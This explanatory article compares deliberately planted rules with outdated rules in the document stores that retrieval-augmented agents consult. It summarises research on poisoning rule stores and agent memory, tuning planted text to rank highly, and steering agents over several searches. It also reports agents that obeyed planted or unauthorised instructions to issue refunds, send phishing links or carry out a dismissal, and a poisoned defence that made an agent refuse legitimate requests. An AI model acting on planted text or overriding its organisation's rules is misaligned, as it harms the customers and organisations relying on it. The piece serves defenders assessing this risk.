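# Retrieval Injection and Policy Bypass in Retrieval-Augmented Agents, Compared with Knowledge-Base Drift

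## How an agent looks up its rules and how a wrong rule reaches it

In retrieval injection, an attacker gets their own text into the material that an AI agent looks up while it works, so that the text changes what the agent says or does. In knowledge-base drift, the documents an agent consults increasingly differ from its organisation's current rules, without anyone intending it. Drift requires only neglect, but both can lead to the same policy bypass, in which the agent takes an action that the current rules forbid or omits a step that they require.

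An agent here is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, choose actions as well as write text. The program shows the model the situation so far, the model picks the next step, and the program carries it out and returns the result, repeating until the job ends. To act outside the conversation, the agent makes tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as looking up an order, searching an archive or issuing a refund. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) separates tool calls that only read, such as a knowledge search, from those that write, such as submitting a transaction or changing an account. A wrong rule can do some damage through what the agent tells a customer, but the agent moves money through write calls.

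Many agents look up their rules using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers or acts on passages fetched from a document store at the time of the request. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Facebook's AI researchers introduced RAG in 2020 to counter plausible but false answers. When the documents are policies, the collection is called the agent's rule store, and fetching the passages to apply to the current case is called policy retrieval.

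### One request, from question to action

For example, a shop might accept returns within 30 days and use an agent to answer customers. A customer who bought a lamp on 10 March asks for a refund on 24 April, 45 days later.

Long before the customer writes, software cuts the shop's policy documents into chunks, usually about a paragraph each. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk length, because long chunks scatter the model's attention and short ones break up the meaning. Broken meaning can matter a good deal for rules, since a cut in the wrong place leaves the number of days in one chunk and the date from which it applies in another. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

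When the customer's question arrives, the same kind of model embeds it too, and a similarity search compares it with every chunk. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, give a compact example from an experimental control system for military drones and robots. Its rule store holds 60 rules, and each embedding has 768 numbers, scaled so that the list has length one as a vector. The score of a rule r for a question q is then the dot product of the two vectors,

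sim(q, r) = q · r,

which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the texts diverge. The system sorts the rules by score and hands the model the top-k, the k passages that the search ranks highest. Here k is 3. The margins can be thin: for a question about an unknown vehicle near a gate, the passage in first place scored 0.852 and the passage in third place, which the experimenters had planted, scored 0.831. Only the order counts. With k at 3, a rule in fourth place might as well not exist.

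The program now pastes the selected passages into the prompt next to the question. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) writes this combined input as q' = (q, D), where q is the question and D is the set of retrieved documents. The model produces its output from this input and what it learned in training. For an agent, the output may be a tool call. In the lamp example, the model reads "30 days", compares it with 45, declines the refund, and never calls the refund tool. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) contains a sample log of a very similar exchange, in which a support agent consults a refund policy file and refuses a refund for an order that falls outside a 14-day window.

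*SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), contrasts the older fixed sequence (fetch once, then answer) with newer designs in which retrieval is a tool and the model decides when to search, what to ask, and whether the result is good enough to stop. So the query that reaches the rule store is often in the model's words, not the customer's. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents at a fictional bank with 698 documents. Each search returns ten documents, and the agent may search any number of times. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 8.7 searches per task and GPT-5.2 averaged 18.5. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card, read together with the transaction history, requires the agent to cancel it. Some of the tools that change accounts are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent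 cannot use them until it finds the right page.

No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is genuine or current. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) write in *ContextNest* that a search index identifies relevant passages, but checking whether a document is approved and up to date requires a separate mechanism. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their system assumed the stored rules were legitimate and unmodified.

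### Why organisations retrieve rules at all

Putting every rule in every prompt would be simpler than looking rules up. One obstacle is the length of the rules, though this is becoming less of a problem. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reports business policy prompts of about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), some of them too long for the model in use. The fictional bank's documents total about 195,000 tokens.

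Agents also follow their rules less reliably as the prompt gets longer. *Signals and Queries* (Marcovitz, 2026), written for the agent framework Parlant, gives three reasons. Models neglect material in the middle of a long prompt. Each instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the prompt grows. The chance of following all n instructions also falls roughly as pⁿ, where p is the chance of following any one of them. At p = 0.99, an agent with 36 rules would follow all of them about 70% of the time, and one with 100 rules about 37% of the time. The formula treats lapses as independent, which real ones may not be, but it is hard to dispute that adding rules makes a lapse more likely.

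Shi and colleagues tried the all-in-one prompt on their bank. With every document pasted in, the best models completed about 12% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 25.5% for the best search set-up. The models date from around the start of 2026 and later ones are stronger, but both methods were tested on the same tasks, and search did about twice as well. Even when the experimenters supplied exactly the documents each task needed, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *HANDBOOK.md*, where agents had to open and apply company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of thirty model configurations in July 2026 satisfied every requirement in 36.2% of trials.

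An agent can't rely on the model's memory for an organisation's rules because, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out, the organisation's internal knowledge was never in the training data. A rule store is also easier to update, since edits take effect at the next search without retraining, but this is true of bad edits too.

Retrieval can miss a relevant policy, and Marcovitz stresses that this is worse than including an irrelevant one. A missed policy can lead the agent to do something it should have refused, whereas an irrelevant policy wastes a few hundred tokens. This is a reason to search generously, but a generous search also brings in more passages that shouldn't govern the case. The all-in-one prompt is the extreme version, because any wrong page in the store would reach the model on every request.

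### The two conditions for harm

A wrong passage sitting in a rule store harms nobody by its presence. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what more has to happen. In their setting an attacker picks a question and the false answer it should receive, and can add a few texts to the store. They wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem and derived two necessary conditions from it:

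- The retrieval condition: the text is among the top-k passages for the question.
- The generation condition: the model gives the attacker's answer when it has the text as context.

They define the generation condition with the planted text as the only context, on the reasoning that a text which succeeds alone is more likely to succeed in company. For an agent the answer becomes an action, and the two conditions combine as

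P(wrong action) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, given retrieved),

counting only wrong actions that this passage causes. If either factor is zero, the passage does nothing. The equation also gives defences their places. A sign-off gate, which is a human approval required before a document version becomes retrievable, lowers the first factor. An action check leaves both factors alone: it tests the proposed tool call, outside the agent's own reasoning, before the call takes effect.

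An outdated rule is a genuine rule that the organisation has replaced or withdrawn but that the agent can still retrieve. It tends to meet both conditions without the work an attacker has to put into a passage. It covers the same subject as its replacement, usually in almost the same words, so it lies about as close to the customer's question and the search is likely to return it. The organisation also wrote it as a rule to be followed, so it is the kind of text that a model acts on.

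Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, make the same distinction in their experiment. They loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. They recorded how often the store returned the revoked policy, which they treat as a property of the store, and how often the agent then acted on it, which they treat as a property of the model. Some of the systems failed on both counts, largely because only the text of the policy went into the prompt. Even where a store had marked the old policy as revoked, the mark and the date stayed in the database. Shen and colleagues call this the standard way of building such applications. A model in that position receives two contradictory rules and no indication of which one was revoked.

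If k is small or the new page uses unusual wording, the retriever can return the outdated rule without its replacement. The prompt then contains no contradiction for the model to detect.

### Sixty days or thirty

Suppose the shop accepted returns for 60 days until the end of February, then cut the period to 30 days on 1 March. Replacing one version of a rule with a later one is called supersession, and the dates between which a version is in force are its effective window. The shop added the new page to its rule store on 1 March but did not remove the old one. When the customer with the lamp writes on day 45, the search returns the 60-day page, and the agent issues a refund that the 30-day rule forbids.

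In a second version of the story, the shop did remove its old page, but an attacker has added a page to the agent's document store that also gives 60 days. This is a planted rule, meaning a passage placed by an attacker that the agent reads as a policy, whether or not it contains an explicit command. If planted text does give the model instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with high accuracy, but such a detector would find little in this page, which misstates the returns period and contains no instructions.

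Suppose the two 60-day pages match word for word. They then have the same embedding and the same score, and they put the same sentence in front of the model, so neither the model nor a filter that looks only at wording can tell them apart. The pages differ only in when they were in force and in their provenance, the record of who wrote a document, who approved it and how it reached the store. Checking provenance exposes the planted page, which nobody at the shop approved, but clears the outdated page, which the shop wrote and approved in the normal way. Shen and colleagues make this point about their revoked policies, which pass every provenance check by construction. A system can catch an outdated rule by checking, when the page is read, that the rule is still in force.

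Deleting old pages on the day of the change may remove rules the shop still needs. Someone who bought a lamp on 20 February and writes on 6 April is also at day 45, and depending on how the shop worded the change, the 60-day rule may still cover that purchase. A rule's applicability is whether its stated scope covers the case at hand, and a rule can be in force for one customer and not for another. Auditors also need to know what the rule was on a past date, which is one reason several of the systems that Shen and colleagues tested keep old records and mark them as invalid.

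For purchases made since 1 March, both 60-day pages produce the wrong result only for requests from day 31 to day 60. Both limits allow a refund up to day 30, and neither allows one after day 60, so a tester who tries the agent on day 20 and on day 70 will miss the error.

### Planted and outdated rules compared

The single refund looks the same in both cases, but the two kinds of wrong rule behave quite differently over many requests and months.

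| | Planted rule | Outdated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker gets text into the store | The organisation changes a rule and the old text stays retrievable |
| Who selects the questions affected | The attacker | Nobody; errors fall wherever the old and new rules differ |
| Direction of error | Whichever way serves the attacker | Always towards the old rule: too lenient after a tightening, too strict after a loosening |
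| Reaction to defences | The attacker can change the text or the way in | None; the page stays as it is, though each later rule change can leave another behind |
| Duration | From planting until someone finds and removes it; the attacker may return | From the date of the change until someone withdraws the page or blocks its retrieval |
| Traces left | An addition to the store with no valid author or approval | A valid author and approval, an effective window that has ended, and usually a newer version |

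Who chooses the questions matters most when estimating risk. For an outdated rule, the shop can calculate the share of refund requests that arrive between day 31 and day 60, which is the largest share the agent could get wrong because of the old page. This calculation doesn't limit the risk from a planted rule, because an attacker who is also a customer can buy the lamp and send the request on day 45. Attackers also don't need to target a particular question. Zou and colleagues assume one chosen in advance, but Solanki and colleagues studied planted rules meant to be retrieved for every kind of request their system receives.

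The difference in the row on defences affects how far anyone can trust a test. If a filter stops an old page today, it will keep stopping that page as long as nobody changes the filter or the search. But a test on last month's planted pages shows only that the filter stops those pages, because whoever planted them can try something else.

An agent can keep applying an old rule long after the company has revised it. Sulpovar and colleagues open with an invented but plausible case in which a procurement agent approves a vendor under a risk threshold that the company revised a year earlier. The archived threshold is in the same index as the current one. An auditor notices the error six months after the approval, and by then no record shows which version the agent read. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation scheme for company agents, describes a more complicated near-miss in which a personnel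 agent retrieves an old leave policy and recalls an exception once made for someone else, but the employee's location has a stricter rule.

The last row of the table assumes that someone wrote down the dates and approvals. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated online retailer whose records contain conflicting versions of some rules. The documents don't show which version is current, and only the simulated operations lead knows. In records like these, a planted page would be about as hard to identify as an outdated rule.

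### When no wrong rule was in the store

A model can also produce "60 days" on its own. Arzanipour and colleagues call an answer that seems logical but is incorrect a hallucination. A returns period is easy to hallucinate because so many shops publish one. If the search finds nothing about returns, the model may make up a figure that sounds normal and issue the refund based on it. The customer gets the same refund as before, but there is no page to remove, so cleaning the rule store or tightening document approval would not help.

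Developers guard against made-up information in the prompt and in their tests. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of retail conversations, the instructions forbid the customer-service agent from giving any return period or condition not in the written policy. Two of Shi and colleagues' 97 tasks check whether an agent refrains from making up information missing from the documents. When the researchers removed the documents, the average score fell to about 2%, and they attributed the remaining score to those two tasks.

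Even when the store contains no errors, a correct rule can be lost on its way to the model. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined the software that trims and summarises a long history to fit the prompt, and found that it could discard or weaken a trusted rule that sat among ordinary messages. This can happen without an attacker, because long logs and routine chatter also fill the prompt. The harm is less certain here, since the agents proposed no unsafe action in a separate behavioural test of 90 trials. Losing a rule removes a restraint but does not give the agent a reason to act, as a wrong rule does.

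An agent can also receive the correct rule and break it. In one task set by Panavas and colleagues, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who is not one of them emails an order for an immediate one. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead. Panavas and colleagues remark that on the surface this is identical to prompt injection, although the scenario has no attacker.

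To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the passages the model had when it acted. If one of them gives 60 days, the investigator must find out where it came from and when it was in force. If none does, the fault probably lies in the search, the prompt or the model. A file name may not be enough to identify a passage's version, because a shop that edits its returns page in place keeps the same name for both versions. Another sample record in *Agentic process evidence* stores a cryptographic hash of the policy file next to its address. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does, so it can show whether the agent read the February or the March version of the page.

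## Estimating the risk from planted rules

A search can return a planted rule only if an attacker has first got it into the store. For planted rules, the chance of harm therefore has one more factor than before:

P(policy bypass) = P(planted) × P(retrieved, given planted) × P(acted on, given retrieved).

Most attack studies start with the planted text already in the store, which sets the first factor to 1. This is reasonable, since researchers can't measure how well a particular company guards its documents. But it means that a reported success rate of 85% or 90% applies only to attackers who have already got their text in. Whoever runs the agent has to estimate the first factor, mostly by working out who can write to the store.

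### Who can write to the store

An attacker with direct write access to the rule store is in the strongest position. Solanki and colleagues assume this access in their study of the military control system, and suggest three ways an attacker could get it: a compromised system that feeds the store, an untrustworthy operator, or a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the organisation gets from a supplier. Their attacker can add rules but can't change existing ones, intercept the operators' commands or access the model's internals. At the shop, such an attacker could be an employee with editing rights to the policy folder, or someone who has stolen that employee's password.

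Many stores also copy documents automatically from a shared drive, a wiki or a website. Everyone who can edit the source can then write to the store, even if the organisation doesn't think of them as authors of policy. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with only this access. The attacker prepares a document that the target system will later collect, knows nothing about how the system works inside, and can't send it test questions.

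Outsiders can add text to the store through email and uploads. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao et al., USENIX Security 2026) lets the attacker add one message to a mailbox that an agent searches, which requires little more than knowing the address. If the shop's agent looks up policies and customer emails in the same index, a planted email can be retrieved as one of the top-k policy passages. Separate indexes prevent this, though the email may still mislead the model.

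The agent's own memory is an easily overlooked source of planted rules. Many agents save notes during one session and retrieve them in later ones, and those notes can include policies. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text gets into memory. An input may explicitly tell the agent to remember something, or the agent may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. The software may also summarise a long session into memory, and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all four cases, the attacker only has to put text into a web page, email, file or tool output that the agent reads while working, and the agent then writes it to memory itself. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

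These routes also differ in how often an attacker can try. An insider who edits the policy folder may get one chance before a colleague notices, but a stranger can send an email every day. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a text that fails once may fail every time. Even so, a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean the overall risk is low where anyone can submit text and nobody monitors it.

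### Retrieval, answers and actions

If an attacker has planted the 60-day returns page, the search may retrieve it, the agent may tell a customer that the limit is 60 days, and the agent may call the refund tool and pay. Researchers have reported each of these outcomes as attack success, so two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same outcome.

Chang and colleagues measured retrieval and behaviour separately, and the two results can differ greatly. They gave an agent one user's messages from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails, and had a language model write ten questions that the user might ask. For each question they planted one malicious email. The agent ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The ranges below cover three methods of getting the email retrieved.

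| Aim of the planted email | Search returned it | Aim achieved, GPT-4o | Aim achieved, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 98–100% | 2–16% | 0–4% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98–100% | 92–99% | 58–84% |
| Run a script that steals files (one agent) | 100% | 2–4% | 18–26% |
| Run a script that steals files (team of agents) | 100% | 56–80% | 36–56% |

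Retrieval was close to certain throughout, so it explains almost nothing about which attacks worked. GPT-4o was far more likely to email every contact than to give the attacker's answer, although changing an answer might seem easier than causing an action. Chang and colleagues describe the model as cautious about overtly harmful text but willing to complete routine email work. Issuing a refund is also routine, and a false returns period contains nothing overtly harmful, so the low figures for running scripts are probably a poor guide to a shop's risk.

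The jump from 2–4% to 56–80% came from dividing the work among several agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code treated the code as coming from a trusted teammate because that agent never saw the planted email or the user's question. A company might create the same problem by having one agent read the policy and another issue the refund.

Even a record of what an agent decided may not show what it did. Shen and colleagues note this limitation in their main results on revoked policies, which count the actions agents selected. They therefore ran a further test in which nine models could call tools over up to four steps.

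An attack can also succeed by getting an agent not to act. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines agents that look for security flaws in software, and distinguishes agents that repeat false text from those whose later behaviour changes. In some of the successful attacks, the agent accepted that a type of flaw existed but dismissed a real instance of it as impractical to exploit. The equivalent for a rule store is a planted rule that leads the agent to skip a required check, which leaves no unusual tool call in the log.

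### One added rule in a store of sixty

Few published attacks target a store made up of rules. In July 2026, Solanki and colleagues published one against their 60-rule store, where a search returns the top three rules. They wrote 20 operator commands, such as securing the gates or sending a drone on patrol, and planted one rule in the store. That rule reached the model's context for 17 of the 20 commands (85%). A rule picked at random from the 61 would be in the top three for about one command in 20 (5%).

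Planting more rules helped the attacker up to a point. With five planted rules in the store, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved passages were planted, which left almost no genuine rules in the prompt. Adding more made little difference.

The paper calls this the corruption of mission decisions, but its score counts a mission as a failure if any planted rule is in the context, whatever the vehicles go on to do. In one of the paper's examples, the operator asked the system to secure all the gates. The top search result was a planted rule that sends every vehicle to one gate. A genuine rule that keeps at least one vehicle at each gate came second, scoring 0.0121 lower. The model received both rules, and the study doesn't measure how often it followed the planted one. The 17 commands are therefore an upper limit on the number this rule affected.

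Besides write access, the attacker in this study had the advantage of knowing which embedding model the system used and how the organisation sorted its rules into categories. An attacker who has to guess the embedding model is at a disadvantage, though not always a large one. On a collection of financial questions, Chang and colleagues found that text tuned to a small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's embedding model. Text tuned to OpenAI's model carried over much better, averaging 74% across eight models.

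The commands were also similar. Nearly all concern gates, vehicles and patrols, so one passage can be close to most of them. Customers ask a shop about deliveries, warranties and gift cards as well as returns, so a single planted page would probably reach a smaller share of their questions. That offers little protection against an attacker who wants a refund and asks only about refunds. Solanki and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knew the commands could do better than 85%.

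Twenty commands is a small sample. If they are treated as a random sample, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 95%. The tests ran in only one simulated scenario, and the evidence for the paper's proposed detector of planted rules is equally narrow.

### Larger stores and reworded questions

Research on this kind of attack grew quickly after *PoisonedRAG* appeared in 2024. Solanki and colleagues give its main result as a 90% success rate with five planted texts for each target question. Chang and colleagues report a 58% success rate for the same method with a single planted text, on one set of ordinary search questions. Both rates measure how often the attack changed the answer.

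These experiments assumed that the user would type the exact question the attacker had prepared for, and that the planted text would stay in one piece. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when neither assumption holds. Earlier evaluations had often used documents too short to need splitting into chunks. In a longer document, a split can fall in the middle of the planted text, and each fragment then matches the question less well. With 128-token chunks and the top three passages retrieved, the best of four earlier methods produced its false answer 54% of the time on the main set of questions. Rewording the questions lowered the earlier methods' success rates by a further 40–50%.

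Ordinary processing therefore weakens planted text, but it is not a reliable defence, because Hu and colleagues went on to build an attack that allows for both problems. It succeeded 88% of the time in the same conditions and lost only 7% to rewording. Success stayed between 86% and 92% across a range of answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack's texts averaged about 31 words, against 115 for the strongest earlier method. A planted rule such as a returns period fits in one sentence, so it is among the planted texts least likely to be split.

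Chang and colleagues added malicious instructions to 11 document collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and asked natural questions. The search never returned the added text in the top five results unless they had tuned it to the question. Tuned text reached the top five nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. The untuned text was a general command to ignore other information, unrelated to the user's question. A planted rule about returns, like an outdated one, is close to the customer's question even without tuning, so the reassuring result for untuned commands doesn't apply to it.

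The size of the collection made no visible difference to the tuned attack. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, which Chang and colleagues measured as the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. In a medical collection where the attack never failed, that score averaged 0.64. In a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. The small size of the mission controller's store is therefore a weaker reason to discount its results than it first appears. A well-kept rule store may be an easy target, since it ideally holds one current rule on each point and so has few other passages to crowd out a false one.

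Chang and colleagues tested only embedding-based search. Some systems also match keywords, or use another model to re-rank the results before the answering model sees them. Hu and colleagues found that their planted text almost always reached the context when the search combined embeddings with keyword matching, and that re-ranking reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 78%.

### Agents that search more than once

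An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to find the right rule after reading a wrong one. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested two search-agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, with four open models from 2024 and 2025. The questions came from three collections whose answers usually take several searches to find. The attacker could plant five documents for every search the agent was expected to make.

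In the main comparison, earlier attacks designed for a single search produced the attacker's answer at most 10% of the time against WebThinker and 0% to 46% of the time against ReAct. The attack from *PoisonedRAG* never succeeded more than 10% of the time. In one logged example, an agent read a planted passage, noted that the information conflicted, and went back to searching for the original subject.

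An agent can resist the attacker's answer and still give a wrong one. With one of the models on ReAct, *PoisonedRAG* got the agent to give the attacker's chosen answer in only 8% of cases on one collection, but the share of correct answers fell from 68% to 44%. The 8% is relevant to an attacker who wants a specific result, such as a particular refund. The organisation should worry about the drop in correct answers, because it has to deal with every wrong answer, whether or not the attacker benefits.

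Choi and colleagues then tried planted documents that steer the agent in sequence over several searches. This attack produced the attacker's answer in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the questions. Merging the same material into a single document reduced the rate from 51% to 6% in one set-up, so the repeated steering seems to account for most of the attack's success. The attacker could normally see the agent's search queries, which some public services display. When the attacker could not see them, the attack succeeded in 23% to 38% of cases in the settings tested.

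It is unclear how much of this applies to rules. In the main experiment, the attacker's answer was a harmful phrase unrelated to the question, which an agent has more reason to distrust than a plausible returns period. Choi and colleagues also assume that the search system has already indexed the planted documents, and they count answers rather than actions. The protection seen in the logged example depends on the agent being able to find a correct document. A second search helps the shop's agent if it finds the 30-day page, but not if the planted page is the only one on returns.

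### Planted text in an agent's memory

Dash and colleagues are among the few who have measured how often outside text gets written into a store. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task with material that contained planted text, and the researchers then inspected the agent's memory. If the text or an equivalent was there, they started a new session with a related request to see whether the agent's behaviour reflected it.

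On average, OpenClaw stored the planted text in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Of the stored texts, 17% affected a later session on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design, because HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw has to choose to search its memory.

The type of text closest to a planted rule was a false statement of fact or policy with no command in it. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of these, and 5.9% of the stored ones affected later behaviour, so about 0.5% of attempts worked. HERMES stored 64.5%, and 42.1% of those had an effect, so about 27% of attempts worked. With the same underlying model, the same kind of text was more than fifty times as likely to work on HERMES as on OpenClaw, so a published average cannot replace a test of the system in use.

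Planted text without explicit signs of manipulation is also harder to filter out. The best of four detectors for injected instructions caught 42.5% of these texts, compared with 84% of those with explicit signs. For email, chat and web tasks, Dash and colleagues put the planted text directly in front of the agent with a label marking it as external, which is simpler than a real deployment. They also count both changed answers and changed actions as effects on later behaviour, so their rates may overstate the risk of a forbidden action.

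*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports a test on OpenClaw in which the attacker told the agent to record in its memory a refund routine that had never existed. Later, an innocent-sounding request to carry out the usual refunds led the agent to issue a batch of them through the payment service Stripe without asking for confirmation. The unaltered agent treats batch refunds as a significant financial action and asks first, so this was a full policy bypass, even though the planted text contained only a false precedent and no order to break a rule. The attacker could give the agent instructions directly, which is much stronger access than sending it an email, and a success rate can't be estimated from a single case study.

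### Attempts that failed

The negative results in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, November 2026) are especially useful because attack papers tend to report what worked. The paper examines SED, a defence that writes its own security rules. A judging model reviews what the agent did. If it finds harm, another model turns the episode into a rule, which the system stores and retrieves in later tasks.

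Noor and Jiang tried five direct ways to corrupt this process, and all of them failed. They tried to get an attacker's instructions into a learned rule, to crowd a useful rule out of the search results, and to make the system merge several rules into an unsafe one. They also planted forged records of harmful actions, which did not fool the judge in any of 10 cases, and split a harmful result into innocent-looking steps, which the judge recognised in all three cases. These samples are small, and even ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

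The attacks failed for reasons that may not hold in other systems. The instructions did not survive because the model that writes the rules turned the episode into a defensive rule instead of copying the text. An ordinary rule store, by contrast, keeps documents as they arrive. The attempt to crowd out the useful rule failed because that rule still ranked high for relevance. In the mission controller's store, however, five planted rules written to rank well took nearly all the places. The result is therefore not evidence that a company's policy folder is hard to corrupt.

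An indirect route did have an effect, but it made the agent refuse legitimate requests rather than bypass policy. When an agent obeyed one injected instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, SED sometimes learned to treat adding people to channels as dangerous. The agent then completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, having completed all 50 before. It still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials. Noor and Jiang cite a similar pattern in Membrane, another defence that learns from experience. Poisoning a fifth of its memory raised attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. A shop's agent that refused refunds the policy grants would also be breaking the rules, and customers would notice quickly.

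The same fault can appear without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes misclassified legitimate but sensitive work as an attack, and the system then learned an overly strict rule from the error.

The indirect route works only if the agent obeys the injected instruction, and newer models often don't. In the screening test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each ignored all 16 injections, while GPT-OSS-120B followed 13 of 16. This is progress against indirect prompt injection, but the results are less informative about planted rules, because a model that has learned to ignore commands in documents must still rely on its policy documents to use a rule store.

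### Public incidents

Attackers are already putting text on the web for AI agents to read. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for signs of injected instructions in a repository that gathers 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Most of what Google found was harmless pranks, simple experiments or attempts to influence search rankings, according to a summary of its findings on daily.dev, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

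The best-known successful attacks involve stolen data. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious email caused an AI system to leak sensitive information without the user doing anything. Such theft depends on retrieved text, but the agent doesn't have to mistake that text for one of its organisation's rules. Dash and colleagues cite security researchers' reports of memory poisoning in Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

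Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, that placed hidden instructions on websites. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. In August 2026, Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* relayed a report that documentation files on more than 100 websites pointed to potentially dangerous code, which many agents installed automatically. This case is close to a planted rule because the agents treated a document as guidance on what to do, but the documents came from outside websites, not from the companies' own policies.

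The nearest public case to a policy bypass comes from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, it reported a live scam page selling supposed military glasses, with hidden instructions meant to make any AI ad reviewer break its own rules and approve the page. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one page but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad reviewer. The instructions were also in the advertisement under review, not in the reviewer's rules.

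There appears to be no public record of an attacker planting a rule in an organisation's rule store and an agent then breaking the real rules because of it. Such a case would be easy to miss, because stolen data may turn up somewhere, but a refund wrongly given on day 45 looks like an ordinary mistake. A company that traced the refund to a planted page would also have little reason to announce it. The lack of recorded cases therefore doesn't put a useful upper limit on how often this happens. An organisation has to base its estimate on who can write to its store and how its agent behaves in tests.

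## Estimating the risk from outdated rules

An estimate of the risk from outdated rules starts from the organisation's own rule changes. For one change, the expected number of wrong actions is

N = r × d × s × P(retrieved) × P(acted on, given retrieved),

where r is the number of requests per day on the subject, d is the number of days the old rule stays retrievable after it stops applying, and s is the share of requests that the old and new rules decide differently.

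Suppose the shop's 60-day page is still in the store throughout May. The shop receives 40 refund requests a day, and 10% of them arrive between day 31 and day 60 after the purchase, so 124 requests are exposed in May. If the search returns the old page for half of these requests, and the model follows it in 80% of those cases, the agent pays about 50 refunds that it should have refused. These figures are invented, but the shop can take the first three from its own records and measure the last two in tests.

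Errors may begin some time after the rule changes. If the 30-day limit covers only purchases made since 1 March, no customer can exceed it before 1 April. An auditor who checked March's refunds would find nothing wrong, even though the outdated page was in the knowledge base all month.

### How a store falls behind

The simplest cause of outdated rules is a copy that nobody refreshes, because an edit to a document doesn't reach the agent until software indexes the document again. A summary the agent wrote from the document goes out of date in the same way. A shop can therefore have the right returns period on its website while its agent still applies the old one.

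An organisation can also add a new version of a document without removing the old one. *GVD* (Dalmia, 2026) describes how versions accumulate in business, legal, financial, healthcare and government repositories as staff revise policies and upload them again. Stating in the new text that it replaces the old one may not help. When Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems plain text describing a replacement, three marked the old policy as revoked in none of the nine scenarios, and the other two did so in four and six.

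A pending approval has the same effect. A sign-off gate holds back good changes as well as bad ones, so the latest version the agent can retrieve is outdated until a reviewer approves the new text.

Exceptions that outlive their reason are harder to spot. Suppose a manager lets one customer return a sofa after 50 days because the delivery was late. The agent saves the decision in its memory and later treats it as a precedent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, gives similar examples. A saved credential can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. Nothing marks these records as expired, and version control doesn't help much because the circumstances have changed but nobody has written a new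 version of the exception. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests whether an agent notices that a later observation has invalidated a stored memory when nothing explicitly links the two.

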